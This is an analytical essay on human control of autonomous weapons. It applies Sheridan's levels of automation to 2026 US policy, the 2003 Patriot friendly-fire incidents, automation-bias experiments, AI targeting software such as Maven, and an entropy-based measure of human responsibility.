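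The law also requires a commander to judge whether a particular attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The answer depends on how much the target matters at that moment, which can change when a battle moves or a ceasefire begins. A weapon might identify vehicles more accurately than soldiers do on average, but that would not help much with this judgment. Certified conditions can exclude some of these situations in advance, provided that somebody anticipates them and the weapon can detect when the conditions no longer hold.

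Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment in close ground combat. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he would not let it make the decision. He argues that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that telling these apart takes an understanding of people that more data will not provide.

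Ramos's own story supports both sides. He had air support, radios and elite troops, and still made the kind of mistake that Cummings wants machines to prevent. The story shows more clearly that somebody could answer for the decision, as he did at once to his commander. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them. He and Cummings therefore disagree mostly about whether machines could ever be certified for use on a city street.

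### US policy in 2026

The directive came under pressure from several sides in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued an update, so the 2023 text may still stand unchanged.

The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's use of AI. It calls for "controllable" systems and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is similar to the monitoring and intervening in Sheridan's account of a supervisor's job. The unclassified text does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not direct the Pentagon to drop it either.

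Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

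Others wanted to change what the directive covers. It applies only to weapon systems, so it may leave out software that just draws up lists of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the existing definitions. A wider definition would at least cover software that largely chooses a target while a human keeps the final approval.

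The Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its own draft of the bill on 10 June, sought to write the directive's standard into law and make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must also record how it selected its targets. The draft would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not require a human to approve each conventional attack, and in it the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. These provisions would become law only if the full Senate passed them, they survived negotiations with the House, and the president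 signed the bill.

The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In October, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The proposed cut and the watchdog's finding matter more for this policy than they would for a fixed minimum level of control, because the American approach depends heavily on tests and reviews before anyone fires.

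The number of weapons to review may soon grow. Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of uncrewed systems across the armed forces. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the start of its initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

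## Where the comparison with Sheridan's supervisor holds and where it strains

Sharkey and the Pentagon disagree about when a person should exercise judgment, but both need someone to notice when a computer is wrong. Sheridan's supervisor and a weapon operator are most alike in having to do this, a problem Sheridan's field has studied for decades.

### Catching the computer's errors

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that a controller could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested how much a computer should help the controller choose a missile for a new target. Sixty-four undergraduates each worked through two scenarios on paper. In one, a chart showed which missiles could reach the target and how long remained to decide. In the other, the chart also ranked three missiles by suitability. For half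 the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because their briefing included intelligence the algorithm could not use.

Students decided faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. The ranking did not make them significantly more accurate overall, and those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain therefore chose a design in which the computer finds the available missiles but does not recommend any.

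The experimenters called the two conditions levels 1 and 2, but these numbers look too low by the wording of Sheridan's scale. The plain chart already offers a set of alternatives, which is level 2. The ranking narrows them to three and favours one, which falls between levels 3 and 4. Sharkey cites the experiment as evidence against having a person approve a single target, but neither condition gave students a decision to approve or veto. It is better evidence against ranked lists, which he accepts with misgivings. The students were also choosing a missile, so they did not have to judge whether a target was lawful.

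The Patriot air-defence system provides evidence from combat, where its missiles killed three friendly airmen during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. (Sharkey's guidelines give the year as 2004, when investigators published their findings.) The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. On 22 March, or 23 March local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery asked for an identification signal, got no reply, and fired, killing both men on board.

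The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had little other information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A longer veto period might have saved the aircraft, though mainly by giving the computer time to correct its classification.

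In the British account, the crew launched the missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, implies that the system was in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. The British version would be level 5 on Sheridan's scale and Hawley's level 6, so even a well-documented accident can be hard to place. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, had warned about the automatic mode in 1992.

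After the Tornado, commanders kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. In effect, they replaced a veto with an approval. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the officer had unknowingly approved an attack, and one battery fired at once. There was no enemy missile to intercept, and the battery's missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

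According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra people may add little protection if they all depend on similar displays.

Hawley thinks that people often can't be expected to supervise a complex automated system reliably. A general described the job to his laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But tighter human control also caused problems. After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Hawley still favours high automation against a mass missile attack, as long as crews are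 experts and know that the system makes mistakes.

More recent evidence gives some support to those who would rely on training. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). (Horowitz is the former official whose office revised Directive 3000.09.) They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who did the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

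In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Being told this made little difference to civilians.

These results do not show that a Patriot crew would do as well. The cadets formed a view before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew first saw a symbol for an incoming missile. The experiment did not test whether people miss a threat when the computer gives no alert. It also cannot prove that training made the difference, since the cadets also had three more years of exposure to AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly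 trained pilots.

People can also err by rejecting good advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew disregarded the identification and shot the airliner down.

### Which decision the level describes

The level that Sheridan's scale assigns to a final approval doesn't cover what software decided earlier, and in targeting software can decide a great deal before that point. Analysts collect intelligence, people or software label what it shows, somebody draws up a list of targets, and a commander chooses from it.

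Suppose software examines images of 10,000 vehicles, marks 200 as likely missile launchers and shows 20 of them to a commander. The commander studies all 20 and rejects three, which is real deliberation, but only about those 20. The software has already discarded 9,800 vehicles without human review, and if one of the 20 is a milk tanker, the commander may have no way to tell why it ranked so high.

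Such filtering can be harmless. Cummings and Guerlain wanted level 7 automation to find missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because a strike could involve 128 missiles and searching through them by hand would overwhelm a controller. An engineer can check how much fuel a missile has, but deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or a man is a fighter requires interpretation, and a mistake in that interpretation carries through to the final approval.

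The US military's Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets, has made this a practical question. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite a press report that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. These facts show that software sped up targeting, but not how long commanders considered each target or how often they refused one.

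Critics went further when they testified to Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Press coverage has also connected the Pentagon's use of AI with a deadly strike on an Iranian school. The strike alone does not show that software chose the target, since planners picked the wrong building in Belgrade in 1999 without such software.

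Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that suggested targets in Gaza, described operators with only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made the most important human decision when they set that level, before any operator saw a target.

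Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that commanders have always depended on others to filter information. Sheridan compared a supervisor's computer to a staff that summarizes its results. A staff of 2,000 can also mislabel a building. But a commander can ask an analyst to explain a doubtful label, and a second analyst may disagree with the first, whereas software may repeat the same mistake throughout a list.

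### Measuring responsibility

Levels of automation also "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", a criticism that the engineer David Kaber noted, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure one part of this responsibility: how much the human, rather than the machine, determines what happens.

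Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that recommends whether to fire, the formula is:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon fires, and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon fires, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty left once the recommendation is known. The human's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines whether the weapon fires, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict it.

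Take a battery whose computer recommends firing in half of all cases and holding fire in the other half. The battery follows the recommendation if the operator approves, and does the opposite if the operator refuses. Suppose the operator refuses at random 5% of the time. The battery still fires in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left once the recommendation is known is:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

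The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. An operator who never refuses has a share of 0. Both work at Sheridan's level 5, so the measure can differ between operators at the same level.

But an operator who decides every case by tossing a coin, and so refuses half the time, gets a perfect score of 1. One who always refuses gets 0, because the battery always does the opposite of what the computer recommends, so the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly. An operator who investigates every case and finds that the computer is right also gets 0, as does one who approves everything without looking.

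The score therefore cannot measure moral or legal responsibility, and Douer and Meyer present it only as a measure of causal responsibility. Moral and legal judgments also depend on people's knowledge, intentions and duties. An operator who approves every strike without checking it gets a low score, but the failure to check is a good reason for blame. Douer and Meyer worry about the opposite injustice, blaming people for outcomes they could hardly influence.

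Their results still cast doubt on the idea that a human in the loop means human control. In their main example, the human's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from things that resemble them. The model leaves out time, so human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems can get the same score. This matters in air defence, where running out of time has opposite results at levels 5 and 6.

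A supporter of meaningful human control could treat a score near 0 as a warning that approval has become a formality. A defender of the American position could answer that the operator is the wrong person to measure. A commander may have chosen the target and set the weapon's limits days earlier, but the formula would count the effect of those settings as the machine's contribution. The score is also an average over many cases under stable conditions. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) added measures for single past events, which would be more useful to an accident investigator.

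### Conditions particular to war

Sheridan developed supervisory control for settings such as undersea work, where conditions were difficult but no one was trying to deceive the operator. In war, an enemy who learns that an air defense battery ignores slow aircraft can send slow aircraft. This undermines the last step in the supervisor's cycle, learning from results, because the enemy may exploit what a crew learned last week. It also undermines Douer and Meyer's assumption that conditions are stable.

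Deception can be an argument for keeping people involved. Hawley called Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, which he left to operators with the time and expertise to deal with them. However, enemies can also deceive people, and did so long before computers existed.

Lost communications fit Sheridan's framework better. His remote machines already had to work with delayed signals, and a robot arm that loses contact can usually stop. If a weapon stops when it loses contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming the signal, but if it carries on, nobody is supervising it. Directive 3000.09 also lets a weapon in difficulty signal for instructions, but they can't reach it when the link is down.

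The number of weapons matters too. If 30 drones each request approval once every ten minutes, one operator has an average of 20 seconds per request, with no time for anything else. Each drone is at level 5, however many the operator has to watch. The operator could approve attacks in groups, but would then know less about each target. Hawley argues that insisting on separate approvals during a mass missile attack could leave the defenders unable to cope.

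The comparison is weakest when it comes to the victims. Aircraft passengers choose to fly, while a family living near a target has not agreed to any risk. People who live near a reactor may not have agreed to its risks either, but a reactor that harms them has failed, whereas a weapon can work exactly as designed and still kill bystanders. Parasuraman and colleagues' risk formula does not include who is harmed by an error or whether they accepted the risk. Supporters of automation can reply that bystanders do not consent to attacks by human soldiers either, and would be safer if a machine made fewer mistakes. This reply is strong if the machine really does make fewer mistakes in the place where the bystanders live.

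### The trouble with a single ladder

A further criticism is that more automation in a weapon does not always mean less human control, although the scale suggests this by running from all human to all computer. A homing missile with a link that lets its operator call off the attack is more automated than an artillery shell, but gives the operator more control after firing. A simple landmine has hardly any automation, yet nobody controls whom it kills.

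The scale is more reliable when it describes who has the authority to make one particular decision. If a battery can fire without its crew's approval, the crew has given up a power it had at level 5, however good the displays are. But that authority doesn't measure how well people understand the situation or how much they can influence the result.

Some researchers would abandon the framework. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether levels help people design or operate highly automated systems, and doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design or operating decisions in complex workplaces.

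Sheridan himself had reservations about the levels. Later writers quote him as saying in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The remark appears to come from *Function allocation* (Sheridan, 2000), an article on dividing work between people and machines. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he also explained that he never meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". Yet the design method he published with Parasuraman and Wickens in 2000 used the levels, leaving the designer to choose among them.
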